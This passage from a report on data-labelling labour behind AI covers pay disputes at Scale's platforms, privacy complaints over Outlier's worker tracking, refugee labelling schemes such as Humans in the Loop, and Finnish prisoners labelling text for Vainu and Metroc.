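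Many workers say they never received their last payment. Park said that company records showed "no outstanding payments or pay-related support inquiries from this program". But a search for open inquiries would miss disputes that were closed without payment. One worker showed MIT Technology Review screenshots of a pay dispute that had gone on for eight months before a customer service agent marked it as resolved, although she had not received her money.

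Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, says that Scale removed him from Remotasks Plus because he was too vocal about lower pay and heavier workloads. Park replied that the company investigated all complaints and might revoke access for consistently low performance, fraud or spam. He did not say which of these, if any, applied to Huggines. A labeller in Posada's study said he asked one morning about hours that a platform had not counted, and found that evening that it had expelled him from the group.

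The evidence of retaliation in North Africa is stronger because there are screenshots. Scale had cut labellers' pay there by more than a third within months, and some labellers had negative balances, meaning they owed the company money. When a group tried to resist, Scale threatened to ban anyone who engaged in "revolutions and protests". Eight workers estimated that a new quota had already removed about 20 people from the project. Park said that the company had brought the project's rates into line with those for similar work and that bugs occasionally produced wrong pay estimates, but neither point explains the threat.

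In Venezuela, labellers on one of the platforms Posada studied discussed a strike on Facebook, where the company's moderators could not delete their posts. They never went on strike, because they depended too heavily on the income. Some were glad to have the work. A former farm labourer who had worked up to 14 hours a day in Colombia told Posada that he preferred labelling at home at his own pace. Despite the sleepless nights, Fuentes said of Appen, "I've survived because of this platform." As at Sama, workers could benefit from the work even if its terms were unfair.

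### Late pay in the Philippines and withdrawal from Kenya

Tan and Cabato's (2023) Washington Post investigation, *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in 'digital sweatshops'*, suggests that Filipinos did not get better treatment than labellers in Venezuela and North Africa, although labellers there had believed so a year earlier. It describes thousands of young people in Cagayan de Oro who label data at home, in crowded offices and in internet cafés. The reporters interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks freelancers, and 34 said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks, according to the text on IHRO World. Many said they often earned well below the minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, though they sometimes earned more.

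One worker, a 23-year-old called Charisse, spent four hours on a task that should have paid $2 and received 30 cents, according to an extract in Rosano's *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'*. She earned under 8 cents an hour instead of 50.

Scale's spokesperson replied that the pay system was "continually improving" in response to workers' feedback, and the company said on its website that it was proud to pay living wages. The 36 freelancers were not a random sample of the 10,000 or more Filipinos who, according to former employees, worked on Remotasks. But according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *Behind the 'A.I.' Boom, an Army of Workers in 'Digital Sweatshops'*, Tan and Cabato used internal messages, payment records and financial statements as well as workers' recollections.

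During its expansion, Scale advertised for labellers in Kenya and held training camps in Nairobi. One woman told MIT Technology Review that she worked full time for a supposedly ethical labelling company, which had reduced her income during the pandemic, and then worked on Remotasks from three in the morning. Two years later, Remotasks left Kenya. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes an email announcing that the platform was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". The email gave no reason and promised payment for completed work. Workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access the same month, according to Computerworld's *Scale cuts off subsidiary's remote workers in several countries* (2024). In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024), Okinyi, who had worked for both Remotasks and Sama, says thousands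 of accounts in African countries were closed.

Kenyan labellers say that Remotasks cut them off without paying what it owed, and the Data Labelers Association was considering legal action when AFP interviewed its vice-president in October 2025. In the AFP report, carried by CTV News, Scale acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. The claim about rule-breaking is hard to reconcile with the email, which mentioned only the workers' location, though some people may have lost their accounts for other reasons. The two sides may also mean different things by "completed". A labeller would reasonably expect to be paid for submitted work that nobody had yet reviewed, while a platform that pays per accepted task might disagree.

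### Newer evidence from Latin America and Egypt

AFP also spoke to Fuentes, who by then was 35, lived in Medellín and worked for five platforms at 5 to 25 cents a task. She said one of them had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after it updated its payroll software. She could not name it because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, complained that some Remotasks tasks took several hours and paid around one cent. The reporter in Venezuela finished 20 one-cent tasks within two hours, so Kanyugi's example is probably extreme. Scale told AFP that it paid at least the minimum hourly wage in every country where it operated, but in a country with a minimum wage of a dollar a month, that standard guarantees workers almost nothing.

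Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025. Half of the respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4 per cent had two or more jobs. The women complained most often about low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by the scarcity of tasks. Mushro argues that labelling attracts women because they can combine it with caring for relatives, but that they then have to keep checking for tasks that may not come.

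The survey is too small to generalise from its percentages. Mushro reports that 68.8 per cent of respondents were women, but no whole number of people out of 30 gives that figure. It is 11 out of 16, so only about half of the sample seem to have answered that question. Mushro recruited partly through annotators' own chat groups and is affiliated with Sapien AI, a labelling company.

Online platform workers in Latin America and the Caribbean earned a median of $2.57 an hour and a mean of $5.48, according to an International Labour Organization survey reported in Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America* (2025). The gap indicates that a minority earned far more than the rest. The survey covers online platform work in general, so labellers may well earn less than the median.

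Several hundred people answered each of the main questions in *Data Work in Egypt*. They earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, well under half the minimum wage of about $149, but they spent only 12.3 hours a week on them. At the reported average of $1.22 an hour, a 40-hour week would bring in about $210 a month. Unreliable income was the bigger problem. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and the largest group's earnings had fluctuated sharply over three months, although that calculation treats missing answers as months without income.

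Three quarters of the Egyptian respondents needed income from the platforms to pay their bills. As in Venezuela, workers had difficulty collecting their money. One described a payment that spent 39 days with an intermediary before reaching PayPal, and 120 respondents had used unofficial middlemen in the United Arab Emirates. Another worker recalled that people who complained together about a rate cut were banned.

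Remotasks was one of 11 major platforms in the study, and far more respondents had used Microsoft's UHRS, so the results are weak evidence about Scale in particular. They suggest that late payment and punishment for collective complaints are not limited to one company. *Data Work in Egypt* contrasts the $1.22 with $4.43 from the ILO's 2017 survey, which it mislabels as the figure for developing countries. The $4.43 was the average for workers worldwide and left out unpaid time, so the comparison is not evidence that pay has fallen.

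### Why desperate sellers and few buyers push pay down

Suppose a client needs 100 labellers and 1,000 people can do the work. If other local jobs pay $2 an hour, the client has to offer about $2. If there are no other jobs, some people will accept $1, and those with hungry children may accept 50 cents. The client can hire the 100 people who will accept the least, so pay could fall by three quarters even though the labels are worth as much to the client as before.

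Having few buyers pushes pay down in a second way. Economists call a labour market with a single dominant buyer a monopsony, and Mushro applies the term to labelling. Suppose a platform can attract 100 labellers at $1.00 an hour, but must pay everyone $1.10 to attract 110. Hiring the extra ten raises its hourly wage bill from $100 to $121, so they cost it $2.10 each, although each receives only $1.10. The platform will therefore stop at 100 labellers even if an extra hour of labelling is worth $2 to it. If there were more buyers, a competitor could hire the other ten at $1.10 and make a profit.

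In Venezuela, the surplus of workers is the better-documented cause, because Remotasks, Appen and Hive Micro all recruited there. After Uber bought the company behind Spare5 in 2019 and restricted access to the platform, large numbers of Spare5 labellers moved to Remotasks. The pandemic then brought in more people. Fuentes's queue on Appen, which once had work around the clock, was increasingly empty. Scale introduced an hourly minimum while trying to attract Venezuelans and dropped it a year later, when it had plenty of Venezuelan workers. The timing is consistent with the surplus being Scale's reason, but does not prove it.

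Platforms can also create a surplus of workers themselves. An investigation for the Pulitzer Center counted more than 5,770 job adverts by Mindrift, another labelling platform, in four months. Mindrift did not promise any work and called the positions "gigs". The investigators argue that such companies use the size of their workforce to win contracts from technology companies. Platforms have no strong reason to stop recruiting when the work runs out, because a registered labeller without tasks costs them very little.

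Pay is much higher where suitable workers are scarce. Outlier, a newer Scale platform, lists jobs for biologists, programmers and speakers of less common languages at $30 to $50 an hour, more than 30 times Scale's average for Venezuela. Labellers with only general skills have much less bargaining power, and many now also compete with AI, as *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* (2025) describes. They can share tips and links to tasks, as Fuentes's chat group does, but a group in one country can't easily hold out for better pay when the platform can send the work to another country.

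### Minors on relatives' accounts

Wired reported in 2023 that minors were labelling data through relatives' accounts. Posada's interviews show how easily this can happen in a household that lives on the work. One couple had four children, two of them adults, and everyone except the youngest took turns on two computers, so at least one of the labellers must have been a minor. The mother said the children only filled in while she and her husband rested or cooked, and that she would not let them work full time.

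Some tasks on the same platform involved pornographic images, and another labeller's family hid their screens from the younger children. A child who takes over a parent's account could come across such a task, and the client would have no way of knowing.

Platforms and payment companies now commonly ask for an identity document and a picture or video of the account holder's face. These checks make it harder for a 15-year-old to open an account, but they do not stop a parent from logging in and letting the child work. People also get round the checks by using strangers' verified accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how a reporter joined a WhatsApp group whose organiser offered verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Nothing indicated that Scale was connected to the group.

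Asking workers for a new face video periodically would catch more borrowed accounts, but it would also subject every adult to repeated biometric checks. It is unknown how many minors the existing checks have kept out.

### The European complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale, partly over Outlier's repeated identity checks. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) describes the complaints, two of which noyb filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. More than 900,000 freelancers do tasks such as writing prompts and ranking answers on Outlier, for clients that include OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale.

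Not all of the platform's workers are in desperate circumstances. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes one worker in Brighton who wanted extra money before starting a PhD. But the complaints are about a form of control that can affect any of them.

noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based group, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of an entire work session. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, adds that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook allegedly ran during the work. DiPLab helped to prepare the complaints, so it is not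 a neutral party, but other technicians can repeat its test.

Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. noyb says that Outlier repeated these checks without explanation and broke European rules on biometric data. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), noyb also alleges that Scale did not answer workers' requests for their own data. noyb wants regulators to fine the company and examine how the platform assigns tasks.

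Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Much of the dispute may therefore depend on whether that agreement is valid consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, consent is valid only if people give it freely. European regulators generally doubt that workers can freely refuse the company that pays them, and a person who refuses the face check on Outlier can't earn anything there.

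Scale has a legitimate reason to check who is working, because people trade verified accounts. That reason justifies an identity check better than it justifies recording every mouse movement, and it does not explain why advertising companies' code would need to run on the page. As of 3 November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

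## Refugees hired to label data

Scale AI recruited Venezuelans through referral codes and a web page, but refugees without a bank account or an identity document that the platform accepts struggle to find work this way. Charities and a few specialist companies therefore act as go-betweens, finding clients, training the labellers and passing on the pay.

These schemes are a small part of the industry. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) identified 116 outsourcing companies that sell data work or content moderation. Nineteen of them advertised impact sourcing, and refugees were only one of the groups they promised to help.

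### From Dadaab to Nakivale

In 2009 Samasource, the non-profit that later became Sama, began a trial in Dadaab, a very large refugee camp in Kenya. Its founder, Leila Janah, had read that a Dutch charity had set up a computer lab there. Boing Boing's *Samasource* (2009) quotes her as hoping to prove that people the world had dismissed as recipients of handouts could work for clients in San Francisco. By June 2011 Samasource had trained 90 refugees, but the work had run out. It had also struggled to keep a manager in the camp, and the refugees' lack of legal status had caused further problems.

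Samasource later returned to Dadaab as the trainer in an International Trade Centre scheme, which had Dutch and Japanese support. The Global Compact on Refugees' *Building livelihoods and unlocking market opportunities for refugees and hosts* reports that the scheme had 83 graduates, some of them Kenyans. They competed for general freelance jobs on sites such as Upwork, not for AI labelling work.

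Humans in the Loop started in Sofia in 2017. Its company labels data for clients such as HP and Oracle, and its foundation runs courses with donors' money. It first hired refugees and migrants in Bulgaria. From 2019 it also sent work to charities in Iraq, Syria and Turkey, which passed it on to displaced people and residents of conflict zones. Many of its labellers are therefore not legally refugees. Humans in the Loop states on its website that 39 per cent of them are.

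| Scheme | Who paid | Work | What workers received | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dadaab, from 2009 | Samasource's clients | Checking business details | Amounts unknown; at least one worker received his pay by phone | Work had stopped by June 2011 |
| Bulgaria, from 2017 | Clients of Humans in the Loop | Image labelling | About €140 a project in 2019 | Running, with 29 labellers in 2025 |
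| Lebanon, from 2021 | Clients of Humans in the Loop, through local charities | Arabic text, later image sorting | €0.014 to €0.04 an image | Running, with 10 labellers in 2025 |
| Uganda, 2025 | ILO | Practice labelling of video and lidar scans | $200 each | Pilot complete; expansion planned |
| Rwanda, 2025 | Save the Children | Practice labelling of images and video | A paid practice project | Pilot complete; expansion planned |

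The Bulgarian figures for 2019 and 2025 come from Humans in the Loop's *Impact report 2019* and *2025 Social Impact Report*. The Ugandan pilot took place in Kampala and the Nakivale refugee camp, and the Rwandan pilot in the Mahama camp.

Little is known about schemes for Venezuelan migrants in Colombia. Alyanak and colleagues list Colombia among 15 places where Humans in the Loop has distributed work, but none of its four active partnerships was there when their study ended. It is unclear how many people it employed in Colombia or what it paid them. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan labeller in Medellín, works directly for commercial platforms rather than through such a scheme.

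Very little of this work has a documented connection with generative AI. Rights CoLab's *Humans in the Loop* lists reinforcement learning with human feedback (training on people's rankings of answers) among the company's services. Twenty people in the Ugandan pilot went on to a course in generative AI. The Dadaab trial was clerical work, and workers in Bulgaria, Iraq and Syria mostly labelled images for computer vision, such as street scenes for self-driving cars. The Lebanese team annotated Arabic text in 2021 and has since sorted images for clients it does not deal with directly. Some of those images could have been used to train an image generator, but there is no evidence that they were.

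### How a refugee's legal position affects pay

The 1951 Refugee Convention requires states to let recognised refugees take paid jobs on the best terms they give to other foreigners, and after three years on the same terms as citizens. But many states have made reservations to these requirements, according to UNDP, ILO and UNHCR's *Emerging practices to improve access to and working conditions on digital labour* (2024). Lebanon never ratified the Convention, as *From refugees to labour migrants* notes. In Dadaab, the policy of confining refugees to the camp once kept 85 per cent of them from working formally, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *RET's Digital Work Livelihood Programme for Refugee Youth*.

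Syrians registered as refugees in Lebanon can get work permits only for agriculture, construction and cleaning. *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks* (Al Hammada, 2024) describes what happens to graduates who find other work anyway. One earned $50 a day for interviews and data entry, while a less qualified colleague who was not Syrian earned $200. A research company promised another $800 to collect data, but paid her $300 after her laptop failed and she submitted the work late. When she objected, the company told her that she had no official contract because a Syrian could not legally do the job. Neither case involved labelling, but both show why permits matter in a dispute, since a worker who goes to the authorities has to admit to working illegally.

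Online work avoids part of this problem. The Convention requires states to let asylum seekers work for themselves even before a decision on their claim. Some refugees may therefore be able to label data lawfully only as freelancers, although freelance labellers lack the protection of employment law.

Refugees can have trouble collecting their pay because rules against money laundering require payment companies to check who their customers are, and many refugees can't pass the checks. Syrian refugees in Lebanon are not allowed to open bank accounts, so they can't use the payment services that Appen and similar platforms require. One of Al Hammada's colleagues transcribed recordings of up to 15 seconds for Appen at $2 each and gave the payment details of a friend in Iraq. Appen would not pay because the names did not match. The friend had to open an Appen account, do all the tasks again and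 send the money on through Western Union.

Some platforms have made it easier for refugees to prove their identity. Upwork, for example, accepts the identity papers that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, gives to refugees. It is hard to tell how common such concessions are, because very few platforms agreed to an interview with the three UN agencies.

Humans in the Loop pays its Lebanese team through a local charity. The labellers can collect the money without a valid residence permit, but they sometimes wait more than two months for it. Elsewhere, bank charges, currency conversion and taxes have taken a large share of the pay. One labeller told Alyanak and colleagues that about a quarter was lost before it arrived, and the company's own audit in late 2024 found that workers in some places could be losing up to 40 per cent. A worker who lost 40 per cent of the company's minimum rate of €4 an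 hour would have received €2.40. In March 2025 Humans in the Loop raised the minimum to €5 and limited the partner charities' deductions for bank and conversion fees to 10 per cent, though its own report for 2025 gives the minimum as €4.80.

Workers also pay for power and internet connections. Members of the Lebanese team often spent $10 to $30 on a stable connection for a project that might pay only $40 to $150, so the connection could take up to three quarters of their pay.

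Complaints had to pass along the same chain as payments, in which the client dealt with Humans in the Loop, the company dealt with a charity, and the charity dealt with the labeller. In 2024 some labellers had no way to reach the company, and one asked in the researchers' survey for "contact information for the company directly without any barriers". Labellers who offered to work and then withdrew received a strike, and three strikes barred them from work for six months. Since April 2025 the company has waived strikes for people who can document an illness or another emergency.

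This was one of 14 changes that Humans in the Loop made during the study. The company also gave all labellers an email address for complaints and began asking at least a tenth of them each quarter, or about 13 of some 125 active workers, what they had received. The study gave the company 6 points out of 10, including full marks for pay. But those marks depended on rules that were only months old, and the researchers had just 19 survey responses and six interviews. The score therefore reflects the company's policies more than what labellers in Syria or Afghanistan now take home.

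A labeller who is unhappy with the company's answer has few other places to complain. International labour law had no standard specifically for platform work before the 2026 treaty, which has a clause on migrants and refugees. Humans in the Loop has an advisory board with a member from each region, but some subcontracted workers had never heard of the board. The company's 2025 report refers to "democratic elections in 2024", whereas Alyanak and colleagues found that staff chose the board's members from applications and that elections would begin in 2026.

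### What Syrian labellers reported

Al Hammada, a Syrian refugee with a degree in medical laboratory technology, wrote her account for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which labellers research their own workplaces. She led the Lebanese team of ten graduates and interviewed them about their pay and mental health. At first they were delighted with the work. She writes of her first paid project, "I felt that I had returned to life."

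The enthusiasm faded as the team learned how little some projects paid. One labeller earned €140 for sorting 10,000 images at €0.014 each. Such projects usually took 7 to 14 days at 4 to 7 hours a day, or 28 to 98 hours in total, which works out at €1.43 to €5.00 an hour. To earn €4 an hour, the labeller would have had to sort an image every 12.6 seconds for 35 hours.

Whether workers earned the company's hourly minimum therefore depended on how accurately the time per image had been estimated. Partner charities make these estimates in short trials. People probably work faster in a short trial than on the ninth day of a project, so the piece rate can end up too low without anyone intending it.

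Corrections lowered hourly pay further. The team had to reach at least 97 per cent accuracy, and labellers received nothing for redoing work that fell short. Sometimes a client sent clearer instructions after the team had finished, and the labellers had to repeat the project without extra pay. If the slowest labeller in the example above had to repeat the project, their pay would fall to about 71 cents an hour.

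Humans in the Loop promised in its *Impact Report 2021* to pay for extra work when clients changed a project's scope. Al Hammada's account suggests that the company did not always keep this promise. It may not have counted clarified instructions as a change of scope, but a labeller who has to sort the same images twice is doing extra work either way.

Few people on the team felt able to turn work down. Projects sometimes arrived only once every few months, and an unemployed interior designer said she took every one, even when she was busy. Al Hammada acknowledges that she added to the pressure by allowing no excuses during a project, because she feared that missed deadlines would make the company reluctant to send more work.

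The interviewer was a team leader who assigns the tasks, so her colleagues may have held back complaints about her. Their complaints about the company are easier to believe because the company had found some of the same ones in its own earlier research. In interviews for the 2021 report, 5 of 16 labellers said that instructions had changed after they started. About two thirds were satisfied that their pay matched their hours, although they were talking to the company that hired them.

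Labellers inside Syria had similar complaints. Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a student who made a film for the Data Workers' Inquiry, describes a colleague who expected to work five hours a day but then spent another five correcting mistakes. Another colleague paid for internet and electricity in advance, but deductions for speed and errors left her with almost no profit. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *From energy crises to earnings cuts* reports that Syrian labellers took unpaid tests that could last days, and that poor training, often in foreign languages, was a main cause of rejected work.

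### Weapons and border surveillance

In June 2019 the sociologist Milagros Miceli, who later co-edited the Inquiry, met a 21-year-old Syrian called Fatma at a labelling company in Sofia. *'I hope this isn't for weapons'* (Miceli, 2024) reports that the company had recruited her in a refugee camp. She was working on satellite images, separating trees from bushes and cars from people and roads. The buildings and vehicles looked familiar to her, and she thought the pictures might show Syria. She whispered that she hoped the work wasn't for weapons.

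Fatma's manager said that the company refused work connected with warfare and that the client made automatic piloting systems for air transport. On its website, the client confirmed that it made these systems but added that the technology was suitable for drones, including surveillance drones. There is no evidence that Fatma's labels helped to build a weapon, but she could not find out whether they had, since instructions to labellers seldom include the client's name or the purpose of the work.

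Miceli gives a firmer example of labelling that affects refugees. Germany's migration office uses software to estimate where asylum seekers come from based on their dialects, and workers on the platform Clickworker supplied voice samples for it. A refugee who does this kind of task could help build a system that is later used to reject a relative's asylum claim.

Humans in the Loop refuses military clients and weapons projects, but Alyanak and colleagues report that its work has contributed to smart-city surveillance and facial recognition. The ban therefore doesn't exclude all the work that somebody who fears border controls might object to. A labeller who objects would need to know what a task is for before starting it, and be able to refuse it without losing the next one.

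In the Rest of World essay *Refugees help power machine learning advances at Microsoft, Facebook, and Amazon* (2021), Phil Jones suggests that Syrians in Lebanon's Shatila camp may be labelling the streets they once lived in for drones that will later bomb those streets. This is speculation, because, as Jones acknowledges, the sites are too opaque for anyone to establish what the labels are for.

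### The case for the schemes and Jones's objection

Sara Faizi's experience is close to what the founders of these schemes intended. She had managed operations at a bank branch in Afghanistan before she arrived in Bulgaria in 2018 with two children. She had no contacts there and spoke no Bulgarian. *Digital lifeline for refugees in Bulgaria* (Simeonova, 2020) describes how labelling let her earn money at home while she looked after the children. At the end of 2021, after taking a business course at Humans in the Loop, she opened an Afghan restaurant.

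Labelling requires little knowledge of the local language, and employers who would discard an application with a foreign name don't see the worker's name. Several women in Iraq and Syria valued being able to earn without a dangerous journey to work. Refugees can also work for companies in countries they can't enter. Alyanak and colleagues found no company headquartered in a richer country that offered to sponsor a labeller's visa.

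On paper, the workers' minimum pay in 2019 was €3 an hour, well above the legal minimum wage of €1.80 in Bulgaria and €0.81 in Iraq.

Jones regards all this as a "refugee-industrial complex", by analogy with the use of prison labour in the United States. He argues that microwork schemes choose people in war zones and slums because they are desperate and can hardly protest against low pay. A labeller who worked with Al Hammada had the same suspicion, and asked whether the team got the work because the company wanted to support refugees or because refugees "cannot demand their rights".

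Humans in the Loop chooses people by need, using a points system described in its 2019 report. Candidates in Bulgaria received up to four points for their legal status, with asylum seekers in camps scoring highest, and up to four for unemployment. They could also gain three for recent work, one for being a woman and one for each dependant. An unemployed woman in a camp who had two children and some project experience would score 14, while a man with citizenship, a full-time job and no dependants would score 4 if he had just joined. This is a sensible way to share out scarce work if the aim is to help, but it would also select the people least able to refuse bad terms.

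A hiring policy therefore can't show which motive a company has. Its response to complaints is better evidence. Humans in the Loop opened its books to outside researchers and raised its pay, which an employer that wanted silent workers would be unlikely to do. But labellers had told it about changed instructions by 2020, and the Lebanese team was still redoing work without pay years later. Negligence and a shortage of money explain that record at least as well as a wish to exploit workers.

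Jones's factual claims also need caution. His essay describes Dadaab's residents labelling videos for Silicon Valley in the present tense, ten years after Samasource's trial there had stalled. In an interview with DigiLabour, he acknowledged there was very little recent information on which camps the companies operated in. The pilots in Nakivale and Mahama show that labelling in camps does exist, but those two involved only 50 people, some of whom lived in Kampala.

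### Whether the work led to stable jobs

The ILO's *Digital labour platforms offer young refugees a possible route to decent work* summarises research from 2021 in Kenya, Uganda and Egypt. The research found that refugees could earn money online where local jobs were closed to them, but that poor working conditions and weak connections held them back.

By 2024 the central problem was a shortage of work. UNDP, ILO and UNHCR report that most workers on online platforms, including 88 per cent of the women, wanted more work than they could get. Demand was stronger for specialists. A Somali refugee in Kenya told the researchers that many refugees no longer had the skills to compete on Upwork. Medical interpreters had a better chance than general ones, but the certificate required a 40-hour course that cost $300. Nearly 80,000 people in or from Ukraine worked on Upwork in the 14 months after the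 invasion of February 2022 and earned more than $200 million, or about $2,500 each. Many had been freelancing before the war, so their success is weak evidence that newcomers who start with image labelling would do as well.

The three agencies call the practices in their report "emerging" rather than good or best, because nobody has yet evaluated them over the long term. They present training at Humans in the Loop as an example, and the ILO supported the company's Ugandan pilot a year later, so the ILO is not independent of this scheme.

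The company's own figures suggest the same shortage. Its 168 active labellers earned an average of €1,421 in 2025. At a minimum of €4.80 an hour, that is at most 296 hours of work, or less than six hours a week. Al Hammada's colleague estimated that €140 paid for ten days' food in Lebanon. At that price, the average labeller's annual earnings would buy food for a little over three months.

Earnings per person have probably risen since 2021. The company reported an average of €646 for that year, but its total of €410,000 divided among 486 labellers comes to €844 each. The number of labellers fell by almost two thirds over the same period. In 2019 the company hoped to employ 3,000 people over five years.

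In 2020 Humans in the Loop and researchers from the University of Edinburgh interviewed 18 of the company's labellers. Of these, 83 per cent were looking for another job because labelling was too irregular. Yamama Najjar, a Syrian who became one of the company's first full-time employees in 2018, later moved to a job in customer support. In 2025 the foundation gave career advice to 150 people, and it says that 41 of them found work as a direct result. There was no comparison group, as there was in the Nairobi trial of Sama's jobs, so there is no way to tell how many would have found work without the advice.

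Permanent jobs at Humans in the Loop are rare. It aims to move at least 1 per cent of its freelancers into its core staff by 2028, which would be two people at the current size. According to its 2025 report, all 50 participants in the East African pilots went "into paid work". The reported income for the 40 in Uganda was $8,000 in total, which equals the 40 payments of $200 they received for a practice project during the course.

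## Prisoners in Finland who label data

Solaiman and colleagues charge that companies employ incarcerated people as crowdworkers. They cite a news report about Finland, where two companies have bought labels from the prison service. Prisoners have even less choice of employer than refugees in a camp. But the Finnish state supervised this work, paid the workers and checked the material beforehand, which nobody did for the labellers in Venezuela or Lebanon.

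### The tasks at Vainu and Metroc

| | Vainu | Metroc |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Company data for sales teams | Data on construction projects |
| Period | March 2019 to summer 2020 | From April 2022; running in autumn 2024 |
| Closed prisons | Helsinki and Turku | Helsinki, Hämeenlinna, Sukeva and Turku |
| Workstations | 10 | 12 at the start |
| Prisoners | A few dozen | Total unknown; 11 women at Hämeenlinna in the first year |

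Vainu's software reads Finnish news, websites and social media for facts about companies. Rahkila (2019), in *Prisoners involved in the development of artificial intelligence*, describes how prisoners trained it by colouring words on a screen, with organisations in green, places in yellow, people's names in red and job titles in violet. The right colour depended on context. In a sentence about the city of Helsinki hiring 1,000 summer workers, the city should be green because it is an employer. Other tasks asked whether an article was about one company buying another. Newcomb (2019), in *Finland Is Using Inmates to Help a Start-Up Train Its Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several people answered the same question, which helps catch mistakes.

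Metroc collects public documents about building projects. The prisoners who worked for it first took a short course on the construction industry. They then read extracts and answered questions such as whether a document contained an approved building permit or named the chosen contractor, according to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*. Their answers trained a large language model for finding and sorting information, so the scheme is less closely linked to generative AI than Sama's work for OpenAI was. Vainu's project has no clear link to generative AI.

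Min reports in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers to improve accuracy* that sessions for Metroc typically last three hours with a break. Finnish prisons set no quota for this kind of activity. Prisoners in closed wards are expected to do something during the day and choose from work, courses and rehabilitation programmes. Officials decided which wards would offer labelling, and prisoners there could choose to do it.

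Vainu's scheme ended abruptly when new managers at the company decided that it was not part of the core business, according to *Prisoners Training AI* (Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein, 2022). The prison service tried and failed to change their minds. Vainu was free to leave, as Meta was with Sama, but the prisoners lost much less than Sama's staff because they could earn a similar allowance from another activity.

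The latest report of the Metroc scheme in operation is from October 2024, when *Finnish prisoners are training AI* (Barry, 2024) described a company that hires inmates from local prisons. It is unclear whether the scheme has continued since then. Finnish prisons have become overcrowded, and Penal Reform International's *Prison work* (2026) finds that overcrowding tends to leave too little staff time and space for work programmes. Labelling should be less affected than carpentry because it requires only a laptop and a table.

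### Why the companies turned to prisons

Only about five million people speak Finnish, and few of them will label text for the rates that platforms pay. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein point to Finland's social benefits, which make such work unattractive even to unemployed people. Vainu used Mechanical Turk for English but could not find enough Finnish speakers there. Machine translation into English introduced too many errors. Labellers also need local knowledge, for example to tell whether "Nokia" means the company, a phone or the town.

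Vainu had given the work to interns and considered using staffing agencies. Its representatives said that cost mattered less than having many people available whenever the software failed to recognise something. Cost and availability are hard to separate, because a company offering ordinary Finnish wages could presumably also have had people on call. Taylor (2023), in *Long hours and low wages*, puts more weight on cost and doubts that Metroc could have found Finns outside prison to work for a fraction of the average salary.

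Both companies approached the prison service themselves. Metroc's founder, Jussi Virnala, who had once been a summer trainee at the Ministry of Justice, phoned a contact. Tuomas Rasila, a founder of Vainu, liked the idea of connecting advanced technology with people outside society. He spoke of "an unwanted, low-end workforce" that could take part in it, and thought the work could be empowering. The companies deliberately recruited vulnerable people and were open about it. Both needed people who would do the work for very little pay, but nothing suggests that either chose prisoners because they would find it hard to complain.

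### Pay, and who gains from the low price

The widely quoted wage of €1.54 an hour is a daily allowance of €4.62 divided by three hours, so a prisoner who stopped after two hours would make €2.31 an hour. The law sets two levels of allowance for all prison activities, and labelling qualifies for the higher one. One Metroc labeller, who used the name Robin, told Min that the pay started at €3 a day and later rose to €4.62.

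Finland has no statutory minimum wage, but collective agreements cover most jobs, and even cleaners generally earn around €10 an hour or more. A prisoner labelling data for Metroc therefore earns about 15 per cent of what a badly paid job outside would pay. Pia Puolakka, who managed the prison service's digital projects, considers the comparison unfair because prisoners don't pay for food or housing. This is a reasonable argument that prisoners need less money, but it doesn't explain why labelling should be poorly paid, since prisoners who do no labelling get the same food and housing.

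Vainu paid the prison service for each completed task. Officials set the price as they would for any prison work, by estimating how many tasks prisoners could do in a given time. The price was within the usual range for clickwork. On Mechanical Turk in late 2020, Vainu offered $0.36 for labelling a business article. If it had paid the prisons the same amount, about 15 articles would have covered one prisoner's daily allowance, and the prison service would have kept the payment for any further articles that day.

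The prison service would have owed most of these prisoners an allowance anyway for folding socks or attending a course. Vainu's payments were therefore largely extra income for the prisons, though they also had to supply staff to supervise the work. Without accounts, it is impossible to tell whether the payments exceeded the cost of supervision. Vainu's gain is clearer, because it obtained Finnish labels at roughly the international price and found them better than those it was used to getting from Mechanical Turk.

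### What prisoners learn from it

Officials see labelling as rehabilitation. According to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*, the work develops digital skills, reading comprehension and concentration, which many prisoners lack. It also suits people who cannot do physical work or who must be kept apart from other prisoners for their safety. Vainu's scheme began in a women's ward of a mostly male prison, and officials also had young prisoners and people in solitary confinement in mind.

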